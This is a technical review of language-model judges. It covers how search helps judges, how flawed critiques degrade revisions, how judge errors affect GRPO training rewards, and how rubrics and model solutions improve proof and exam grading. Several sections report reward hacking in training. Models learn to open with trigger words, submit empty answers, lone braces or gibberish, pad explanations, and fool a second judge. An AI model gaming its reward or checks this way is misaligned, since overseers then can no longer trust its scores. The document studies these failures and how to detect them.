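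In *SAGE*, Badshah and colleagues report that their system reached substantial to perfect agreement with human judges on several sets of questions. They argue that judges without outside evidence accept too many wrong answers, invent reasons for doing so and do much worse on questions outside their training data. When they removed parts of the system, they found that both the search results and the repeated summarizing and refining contributed to its performance.

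Search suits questions whose answers someone has published. No website states Abigail's expense for 2023, so a judge with search could find the rule for low-value leases but would still have to calculate the expense. *SAGE* suggests giving the judge a calculator or a code interpreter for such tasks. Search results can also be outdated or incomplete, and the experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that a judge may not notice.

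### When a model acts on the judge's complaints

A wrong verdict does more damage when a model uses it to revise its work. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a banned letter. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses that met 84% of the 1,664 requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, the models revised them based on its criticisms, and the program checked them again.

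The judge saw only the response in one version of the experiment, and also saw the instruction in another. For comparison, the researchers told the models only to revise, or gave them the program's list of the requirements they had missed. They then ran similar tests on HaluEval questions and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems.

| What the model received | IFEval: requirements met | HaluEval: correct answers | GSM8K: correct solutions |
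|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before revision) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Complaints from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| A true report of the faults | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, when the models revised their responses using complaints from the judge that had not seen the task, they fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 that had been met. When they were only told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The complaints therefore led the models to break about six times as many requirements without helping them find more faults. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about something that was already right. The other 146 were side effects of changes made elsewhere in the response.

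On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell with each round of the process, from 85% to 73% after the first, 71% after the second and 68% after the third.

Few teams would hide the whole task from a judge, but many show it the user's message without the system prompt, which may contain the developer's rules about format or length. When Kumar and colleagues imitated this by removing the requirements from the user's request, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. The HaluEval test was also realistic, since the judge saw the question and lacked only the passage containing the facts. In that test, the complaints did about as much harm as an instruction to revise.

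Showing the judge the material did not always improve the results. Gemini's criticisms of GSM8K solutions were mostly wrong even when it could read the problem, and the models' final scores were slightly lower than their initial ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, results improved on all three tasks, by 7 points on the IFEval subset, 16 on HaluEval and 6 on GSM8K.

Telling a model to revise its answers improved results on IFEval but worsened them on GSM8K, where it spoiled 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues think this is because a model can reread an instruction and check its response against it, whereas it has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so it treats the solution as wrong and changes it. A team that plans to use a judge's complaints for revision should therefore also run the same revisions without the complaints on a sample with known answers,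 and keep the original outputs for comparison.

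## Using the judge as a training reward

Training on a judge's verdicts changes the model itself, so a mistake that the judge makes often enough can affect how the model answers every question. This differs from using a verdict to revise one answer, where a mistake harms only that answer.

### From verdicts to a changed model

Most open reasoning models now learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used for DeepSeek-R1. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often eight, and the judge scores each one, giving 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The training program subtracts the group's average from each score to get that answer's advantage. It then adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

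Suppose a model answers Abigail's lease question eight times and gets the correct answer, $7,875, three times. A perfect judge gives those three answers 1 and the other five 0. The average is 0.375, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. If the judge also accepts one wrong answer, $10,500, the average rises to 0.5, and that answer gets the same advantage as the right ones, 0.5. If the judge gives all eight the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

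### Why random errors scale the signal by J

Suppose the judge's errors are random, so that they depend only on whether an answer is right. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and s for the share of the model's answers that are right. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. The group's average score is

s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR

Subtracting this from each kind of answer's average reward gives the average advantages:

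- Right answers: (1 − s)(1 − FPR − FNR) = (1 − s)J
- Wrong answers: −s(1 − FPR − FNR) = −sJ

With a perfect judge, J is 1 and the advantages are 1 − s and −s. Random errors therefore multiply both by J. If J is positive, the model still moves towards right answers, but more slowly. If J is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if J is negative, the model moves towards wrong ones.

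On MATH-500, the rule checker has a J of 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.90, and the model verifier has a J of 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.50. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps.

That estimate is less reliable for hard questions, because standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The advantage gap between right and wrong answers becomes J/σ, where σ = √(a(1 − a)) and a is the share of answers the judge accepts. The next table compares this gap with the one a perfect judge would give.

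| Judge | J | Gap when half the answers are right | Gap when a tenth are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Rule checker | 0.90 | 90% | 94% |
| Model verifier | 0.50 | 51% | 31% |

When right answers are rare, a perfect judge accepts few answers, so σ is small and dividing by it gives each success a large weight. False positives increase σ and remove most of that extra weight. A judge that accepts too many answers is therefore especially harmful on hard questions, even before the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

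Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python problems. They treated the unit tests as correct, flipped some of their verdicts at random and trained Qwen2.5-3B for 1,410 steps, with five runs for each setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
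| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow J closely, but the two rows with a J of 0.3 differ. A likely reason is that, for a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, the formula gives a J/σ 2.3 times as large when all the errors are false negatives as when none are. Rad and colleagues instead explain the difference with their result on the last stage of training, but that result predicts faster progress without false negatives, and the setting without them did worse.

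They argue that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy, although their runs were too short to show this. Their theory also has an exception when developers penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, as many do. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A lower J weakens the reward, so the model stops at a lower accuracy however long it trains.

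If the error rates are known, the training program can correct for them by replacing each reward r with (r − FPR)/J, which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The program has to apply the correction after dividing by the standard deviation, because that division would otherwise cancel it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that this kind of correction is exact on average when the program only subtracts the group's mean, and approximate when it also divides by the standard deviation. But dividing by a small J magnifies chance variation, and the method assumes the errors are random.

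### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random errors in the reward can do surprisingly little harm to training. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. Other models are less robust, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards.

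A judge with an exploitable error can start with a much higher J and still do far more damage. Suppose a judge's only fault is that it accepts any answer beginning with "Certainly". If 1% of the model's wrong answers begin that way, the false positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. But every answer with that opening earns a reward of 1, while the average reward on a hard question might be 0.2, so training makes the opening more common. Once every answer begins with "Certainly", the judge accepts them all and J falls to zero, even though the judge itself has not changed.

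*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments of this kind on arithmetic problems and concludes that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts the outcome well. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct judge, stalled at 64.3% when the judge wrongly rewarded "Certainly" as an opening, and fell to 0.6% when the judge wrongly rewarded the word "python". The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much more reward it earned by doing so. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, presumably because honest answers already earned about as much reward.

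Models also find such errors when nobody planted them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge tended to accept phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

Some errors follow a pattern that the model can't use. Unit tests that passed some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. Wrong references do more harm. Replacing references with the model's own wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. A related correction, which needs only the false negative rate, did not help even when researchers supplied the true error rates. The correction also assumes that errors are random, but these errors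 follow the model's own mistakes.

Models can learn to avoid false negatives too. One model began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English, and others learned to put their final answers in the box that Math-Verify expects. Boxing answers is harmless, but answering in Chinese would be a serious fault in a product for English speakers.

### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse model

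Huang and colleagues tested whether a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicts how well it works in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with three judges. The first was the rule checker Math-Verify alone. The other two also used Math-Verify, but passed the answers it rejected to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One used a general reasoning model, and the other used the same model after extra training for verification.

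The extra training raised the verifier's precision on difficult comparisons from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But the verifier with this extra training was the only judge the model exploited.

| Judge | Best average score on six mathematics tests | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | – |
| Rule checker only | 55.0 | No |
| Rule checker, then general model | 57.3 | No |
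| Rule checker, then trained verifier | 55.6 | Yes, from about step 450 |

To detect exploitation, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the model's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 steps, the trained verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks fell steeply. The model had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. The score of 55.6 comes from the best checkpoint, before the collapse.

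The general model's weaknesses may have gone unexploited in training only by luck. When Huang and colleagues gave the two verifiers deliberately empty answers, the general model accepted 23.6% of them and the trained verifier accepted 29.5%. The researchers suspect that the model in training was not strong enough to find the general model's weaknesses. If so, a stronger one might find them.

A third type of verifier was more robust. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and its 3-billion-parameter version accepted only 0.2% of the empty answers. In a training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives an answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. xVerify was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but its results are a good reason to test this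 kind of verifier first.

### A task where the true reward is known

GPT-4o can also make mistakes, so its marks only estimate the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly.

The task was to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can find every minimal set of features that settles the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest. The researchers introduced one fault at a time into the judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

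| Judge used for training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| No fault (two runs) | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing (two runs) | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Relies on a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability (two runs) | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough (two runs) | 0.667 and 0.639 |

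The last judge has a loophole, because citing every feature is always enough to settle a decision. In one run, the number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6, although three can be enough. In the other run, the judge's average score on new policies reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

The judge that checked only the decision failed in another way, because the model already got nearly all the decisions right. Every answer in a group usually earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The judge with an outdated policy was often wrong about how good an explanation was, but it still usually ranked the better one higher, and GRPO relies mostly on that ranking.

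Random misreading did more harm here than the theory of J suggests. With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one affects about 80% of explanations. The theory also covers simple verdicts, while these scores are graded. With a 5% chance of misreading each feature, the true score still rose to 0.821.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a judge that scores too generously is more dangerous than one that scores too harshly. When they repeated the experiment with other software and settings, the judge that checked only for sufficiency did worse than the faultless one in all ten comparisons, and in seven of them by more than twice the standard error. But the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and they could not explain why it was smaller. They also trained only small models on one unusual kind of task, so the direction of the effect is better supported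 than its size.

### Learned preferences

Most requests have no answer key, so developers often train a reward model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))), where R is the score. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores 2 points higher.

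This makes training possible on almost any request, but the scores reflect whatever influenced the people's choices. If they tended to choose confident answers, the model in training can score higher by sounding confident. Gupta and Joshi cite earlier work showing that training against a learned reward eventually makes the model worse by the standard the reward was supposed to represent.

Reward models can also be too strict. AceMath-7B-RM, which scores mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its J is 0.59, and the theory suggests that a model trained on its scores would learn slowly rather than exploit its errors. But the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, and a model in training may produce more convincing ones.

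### The model's own majority vote

A model can also supply its own reference answers. It answers each question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as the reference and rewards the answers that match it. Gupta and Joshi report that in one early experiment, only 37% of these reference answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

For example, suppose a model answers the lease question ten times. Two answers give $3,000, one gives the correct $7,875, and the other seven give seven different wrong figures. The most common answer, $3,000, becomes the reference, so the two answers that match it wrongly earn 1 and the correct answer wrongly earns 0. The other seven correctly earn 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right even though the reference is wrong.

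When the majority answer is right, every reward is right, apart from any errors in matching. For 92% of all rewards to be right, about 87% must have been right on the other 63% of questions, where the majority answer is wrong, since 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 ≈ 0.92. But all of those correct rewards are zeros given to wrong answers, and every answer that earns a 1 on those questions is wrong.

Training then makes the majority answer more common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. If each update doubled the odds, an answer that started at 20% would rise to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%, whether it was right or wrong. In the lease example, once nine of the ten answers are $3,000 and the tenth is another wrong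 figure, only the tenth gets the correct reward.

Rewarding a model for matching its own majority vote helps when its most common answer is usually right. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and at first the majority vote worked as well as the answer key. Later, accuracy fell while the training reward kept rising. They tried many settings, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

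The doubling argument doesn't fully explain the collapse. If the model only became more certain of its first choices, it would stay right wherever its first majority was right, but He and colleagues describe runs in which almost none of the rewards were correct by the end. Their argument treats each question separately, but every update changes the same model, so a habit learned on one question can spread to others.

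The results with smaller question sets support this explanation. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. The model also moved less from its starting point with 32 questions than with 512. Training on 32 questions improved scores on other tests even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong, perhaps because the model became more decisive on questions where its first choice was right. Majority voting is therefore reasonable for a short run on a small set, but not as a replacement for an answer key in a long run. Occasional checks against an outside source can prevent much of the damage.

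### Rewarding the probability of the reference

VeriFree and RLPR use a reference answer but no checker. The model writes its reasoning, then the training program inserts the reference as the final answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it. Reasoning that makes the reference more probable receives a higher reward.

Suppose that after a particular line of reasoning, the model would give 7,875 as its answer 30% of the time. If the program sampled an answer and checked for an exact match, the reward would be either 1 or 0, with an average of 0.3. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.3 directly, which keeps the same average but removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

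The two are equivalent only if there is one correct way to write the answer. If the model splits its probability between "7,875" and "seven thousand eight hundred and seventy-five", it gets credit only for the form in the reference. In Gupta and Joshi's view, the method trades the false positives of a model verifier for the false negatives of exact matching. Adding equivalent answers to the reference helped VeriFree only slightly.

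The length of the reference answer also affects its probability. A model processes text in short pieces called tokens, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give a product of 0.35. RLPR uses the average, which is still 0.9, so it doesn't penalize a reference merely for being long. On general questions, RLPR's reward ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for a rule checker. These figures come from fixed sets of answers, and the experiments of Huang and colleagues show that such results can be a poor guide to how a reward performs in training.

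### Training with references on open-ended tasks

References can also guide training when there is no single right answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* describes experiments in which Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B judged their own answers using a reference. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote references for 60,000 instructions for about $40 in total.

The two models first learned to imitate these references. Each then wrote five answers to every instruction and compared them in all ten pairs, using the reference as a guide. The researchers trained each model on its best and worst answers to each instruction with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. For comparison, they repeated this step with other judges, including ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preferences.

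The table gives scores on two sets of user requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which compare a model's responses with GPT-4's.

| Judge used after the imitation stage | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| The model itself, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
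| The model itself, with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Models trained by judging themselves with a reference scored, on average, 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than those that judged themselves without one. They also roughly matched ArmoRM without using any preference data. The smallest gain, 2.3 points for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. The gains were clearest for coding and mathematics, where a reference can show that an answer is wrong.

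The main limitation is that language models scored both tests, GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. The results therefore show that model judges preferred the new answers, but people might not. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which a model trained against one judge learned to fool both that judge and a second, supposedly trustworthy one. That model won 89.6% of comparisons on creative writing in a later version of Arena-Hard. Nothing suggests that the judges were fooled here, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

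The measured gain from using references also depends heavily on the test. In a trial with weaker references, written by GPT-4o-mini for Llama, judging with the references instead of without them added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The gains should not differ this much between two tests of general helpfulness that compare the same pair of models. Having people compare a sample of the outputs would help show which result is more accurate.

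### The dispute over random rewards

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, even though a reward that ignores the answer has a J of zero and should teach a model nothing. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

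Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations for why Qwen's mathematics score can rise even when the rewards carry no information. The first concerns clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of an output. Its supporters argue that clipping favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen often solves mathematics problems by writing code, which works well, so doing it more often raises its score.

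The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training might then only help it recall answers it had memorized. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

Supporters of the third explanation think the gains depend on how strong the model is to begin with. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and they found improvements in some models outside the Qwen family.

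Memorization best explains why the gain was so large on MATH-500 and so small on AIME 2025. It doesn't easily explain gains in other model families, and the experiments used different prompts and settings, so more than one explanation may be right. The dispute also casts some doubt on the experiment with 40% reversed rewards, which used a related Qwen model and the same test. A team can protect itself by including a run with random rewards and testing on problems published after the model was trained.

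### What to log during a run

In most of the failures above, the training reward looked healthy, so the log has to include things that the reward can't show.

- **A trusted score.** At each checkpoint, have people or a different, stronger judge mark a sample of the model's answers to training questions, and plot the results beside the training reward.
- **Both error rates.** Measure false positives and false negatives separately on the model's current answers, at least at the start and end of the run.
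- **Groups with identical scores.** If their share rises sharply, the model has little left to learn from this judge, or has found something that the judge always accepts.
- **The form of the answers.** Record their length, their most common openings and how many are empty, as well as anything specific to the task. Arunkumar and colleagues found the padding by counting cited features, while the number of words looked normal.
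- **Results for each question.** In one set of majority-vote runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy held steady or rose.
- **Several runs.** When half of ten otherwise identical runs collapse, a single successful one proves little.

If the team uses a majority vote, it also needs a small set of questions with known answers to track how many rewards are right. The share of majority answers that are correct is a poor substitute, as the gap between 37% and 92% shows.

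If the training reward rises over several checkpoints while the trusted score stays flat or falls, the team should pause the run and read the answers that received the highest rewards. An exploit such as a lone brace or an empty answer is obvious on reading. The team can then fix the judge and restart from a checkpoint saved before the two scores diverged, since a model that has learned the exploit may keep using it.

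## Grading long answers with model solutions and rubrics

The lease question is easy to check because every right answer contains the same two figures. A proof may contain no final figure, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines. A medical answer can name the right illness but omit the most important warning. A long essay in a German public-law exam can reach the correct conclusion despite missing or faulty analysis. The judge has to decide how much of such an answer is good, but a model solution shows only one way to get everything right.

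### From a model solution to a marking scheme

Graders usually split the model solution into steps and assign marks to each one. The table shows the steps for Abigail's lease, worth one mark each, and the marks given to an answer that leaves the first $3,000 payment out of the total.

| Step | Model solution | Answer | Mark if figures must match | Mark if method counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Treatment | Low-value assets, so spread the payments evenly | Same | 1 | 1 |
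| 2. Annual cost | $21,000 over two years: $10,500 | $18,000 over two years: $9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Expense for 2023 | Nine months of that: $7,875 | Nine months of that: $6,750 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Accrual | Less the $3,000 paid: $4,875 | Less the $3,000 paid: $3,750 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 1 | 3 |

The answer contains one mistake, so 3 out of 4 is a more accurate mark than 1. But a judge that compares it with the model solution will find three wrong figures, and may well give the lower mark unless the scheme specifies that steps 3 and 4 are marked on method.

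Errors do more damage in proofs, because a false lemma in the second step can leave the later steps without support, so marking schemes often cap the marks a flawed proof can earn. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give an example from the 2025 US olympiad, where the task is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme awards one mark for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a counting argument, two for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and two for a lemma that completes the proof. A proof with a flawed lemma can earn at most 5 of the 7 marks, and one that stops after the counting argument can earn at most 3.

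A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote that scheme from the problem and its reference solution. It had to reserve at least four marks for the main idea, list observations that earn no marks, and apply only the largest deduction. Experts judged about 85% of the resulting schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. Their most serious complaint was that many schemes gave marks for merely stating a lemma or formula. They also found that partial marks tended to follow the reference solution step by step. For one problem, the human-written scheme instead gave marks for how strong a bound the student had proved, by any method.

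### What a proof grader needs to see

Ma and colleagues then tested which materials help a judge. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. When two experts marked the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Six models graded the proofs with the reference solution, the marking scheme, both or neither. The table gives the average distance between the models' marks and the experts' marks.

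| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge much more than the reference solution did. Adding the solution to the scheme improved only o3. The other five judges did worse with both than with the scheme alone, although the difference for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 is too small to matter.

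Part of the scheme's advantage is that the experts had used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution and a newly generated scheme, its average error was 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote the scheme. The error was 1.33 with the solution alone, so the new schemes provided only a third to a half of the original scheme's benefit. The rest apparently came from using the experts' own scheme. A team that wants its judge to reproduce human marks should therefore give the judge and the human markers the same scheme. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgment while marking, which may have pulled their marks towards the models' marks.

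Without a model solution or rubric, judges were too generous to bad proofs. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 marks, o3 gave an average of 1.7 marks too many. It gave full marks to one proof, calling it essentially correct. With both documents, it found that a central inequality in that proof fails for some values and gave it 1 mark. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two verdicts differed most and found that 80% combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error. The excess generosity was worst on problems that o3 could not solve itself, as with the finance questions that Krumdick and colleagues used.

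Google DeepMind's IMO-GradingBench shows how hard it is for models to grade long answers without a model solution or rubric. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 olympiad proofs into four categories: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

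The same researchers also built a grader that receives a reference solution and guidelines. Its average scores for 14 models had a correlation of at least 0.93 with human scores. Comparing this with the 54.0% figure doesn't show how much the reference contributes, because the correlation uses averages over 30 problems, in which errors on individual proofs partly cancel out. For the same reason, a grader can be good enough to rank models but too unreliable to mark one student's proof.

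A third experiment found a smaller benefit from giving models a reference solution and marking scheme. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 48 flawed proofs, made by inserting errors into reference solutions to six olympiad problems. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a two-mark disagreement four times as much as a one-mark disagreement. The experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No model exceeded 0.53 without the reference solution and scheme, and none reached 0.70 with them. The average gain was only 0.06, and some small models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without them because they could not follow the reference solution.

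Perhaps the gain was small because every flawed proof was an edited copy of the reference, and a judge may take the close resemblance as a sign that the proof is right. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model defend each of the eight possible marks and then score the defences repeatedly, scoring the promising ones more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.46, its best result with majority voting, to 0.63. It did not improve DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement, which was already 0.66.

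### Valid answers by another route

A student could divide Abigail's $21,000 by 24 months and multiply the resulting $875 by nine. This gives the right expense, but the student never states the annual cost of $10,500, so a judge that follows the scheme literally would withhold the second mark.

Human graders generally have instructions to prevent this. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, told its 48 experts to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it used a different method from the reference. Language models can receive similar instructions. The prompt that Ma and colleagues used tells the judge to match each step of an unfamiliar proof with the checkpoint that plays the same logical role, and to ignore a missing step if the other method doesn't need it. A grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing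 models on mathematics, has almost the same rule.

Only a strong judge benefited from this freedom. With both documents, o3's average error was 0.96 under the flexible prompt and 1.10 under a strict one that penalized departures from the scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the strict prompt (1.23 against 1.34 for Gemini). But these averages cover all the proofs, most of them flawed, so a strict prompt could lower the average error while unfairly marking down the few proofs that were valid but unusual. Luong and colleagues found that their own grader was sometimes too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions, even though it had a reference and guidelines.

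Another remedy is to supply more than one model solution. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that single-step graders gave too many marks to weak and partly correct proofs, and that a multi-step process with a set of candidate reference solutions worked substantially better. For the lease, adding a second solution that counts by the month would fix the problem. A team can also test for unfairness by collecting correct answers that use other methods and counting how many lose marks.

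### When the examiners disagree

All these comparisons treat the human mark as the right one, but human graders agree less often about reasoning than about final answers. *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, had several people grade 43 questions. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the response contained faulty logic.

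Graders can disagree much more in law. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026, in *GPBAM*) cite studies in which many examiners regraded the same German law-exam answers. The lowest and highest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

Three examiners gave the same Thai bar exam essay marks of 1, 7 and 8, even though they had written the exam questions and reference answers themselves and graded under the same official regulation. Under that regulation, a correct conclusion earns 7 or 8 marks with good reasoning and at most 1 with unusable reasoning. The candidate reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive provision, and the regulation doesn't specify whether reasoning with that omission is good or unusable.

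The examiners' three marks average 5.3, so the models' marks of 5.5 to 6 look accurate, although no examiner gave a mark near them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* compared the examiners with 26 models on 15 answers. On the ten where the regulation was clear, people and models were equally consistent. On the other five, one examiner was far stricter than the other two. In the cases where the decisive provision was missing, 22 of the models gave marks at or near those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. A judge chosen for its agreement with the average mark will tend to mark such cases as the majority does. The examining body could instead decide how many marks to deduct for the omission and add this to the marking scheme.

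The German benchmark, GPBAM, contains 81 practice cases from the University of Passau. Each has a description of the facts and a model solution, which averages 7,080 words and cites about 52 legal provisions. The AI being tested writes a complete legal opinion on the case, and three openly available models act as judges, each scoring it from 0 to 100 against the model solution. The final score is the median of the three. As a check, the model solutions themselves were graded and scored 100, while solutions to the wrong case scored 0.

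Taking a panel's middle score limits the influence of one eccentric judge but can't correct a mistake that two or three judges share. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that such mistakes are common. They gave the same 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion to several judges, including Jev, a typed decision model that returns only probabilities. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the verdicts from three language models matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the judges erred independently. Panels can still help. Al Zubaer and colleagues describe a comparison of 27 models on German exam scripts in which pooling several models matched the examiners better than any single model did.

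### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train models on questions with no single right answer. A language model usually writes the rubric, and it writes a better one when it has a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that in the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments, models scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them.

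The lease example suggests why. A rubric writer who doesn't know the solution can't write "gives an expense of $7,875". They can write only "states the expense for 2023", and a wrong answer of $3,000 meets that criterion.

A good rubric still needs a reliable judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and had three frontier models check the answers against them. A credit counted as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

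| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
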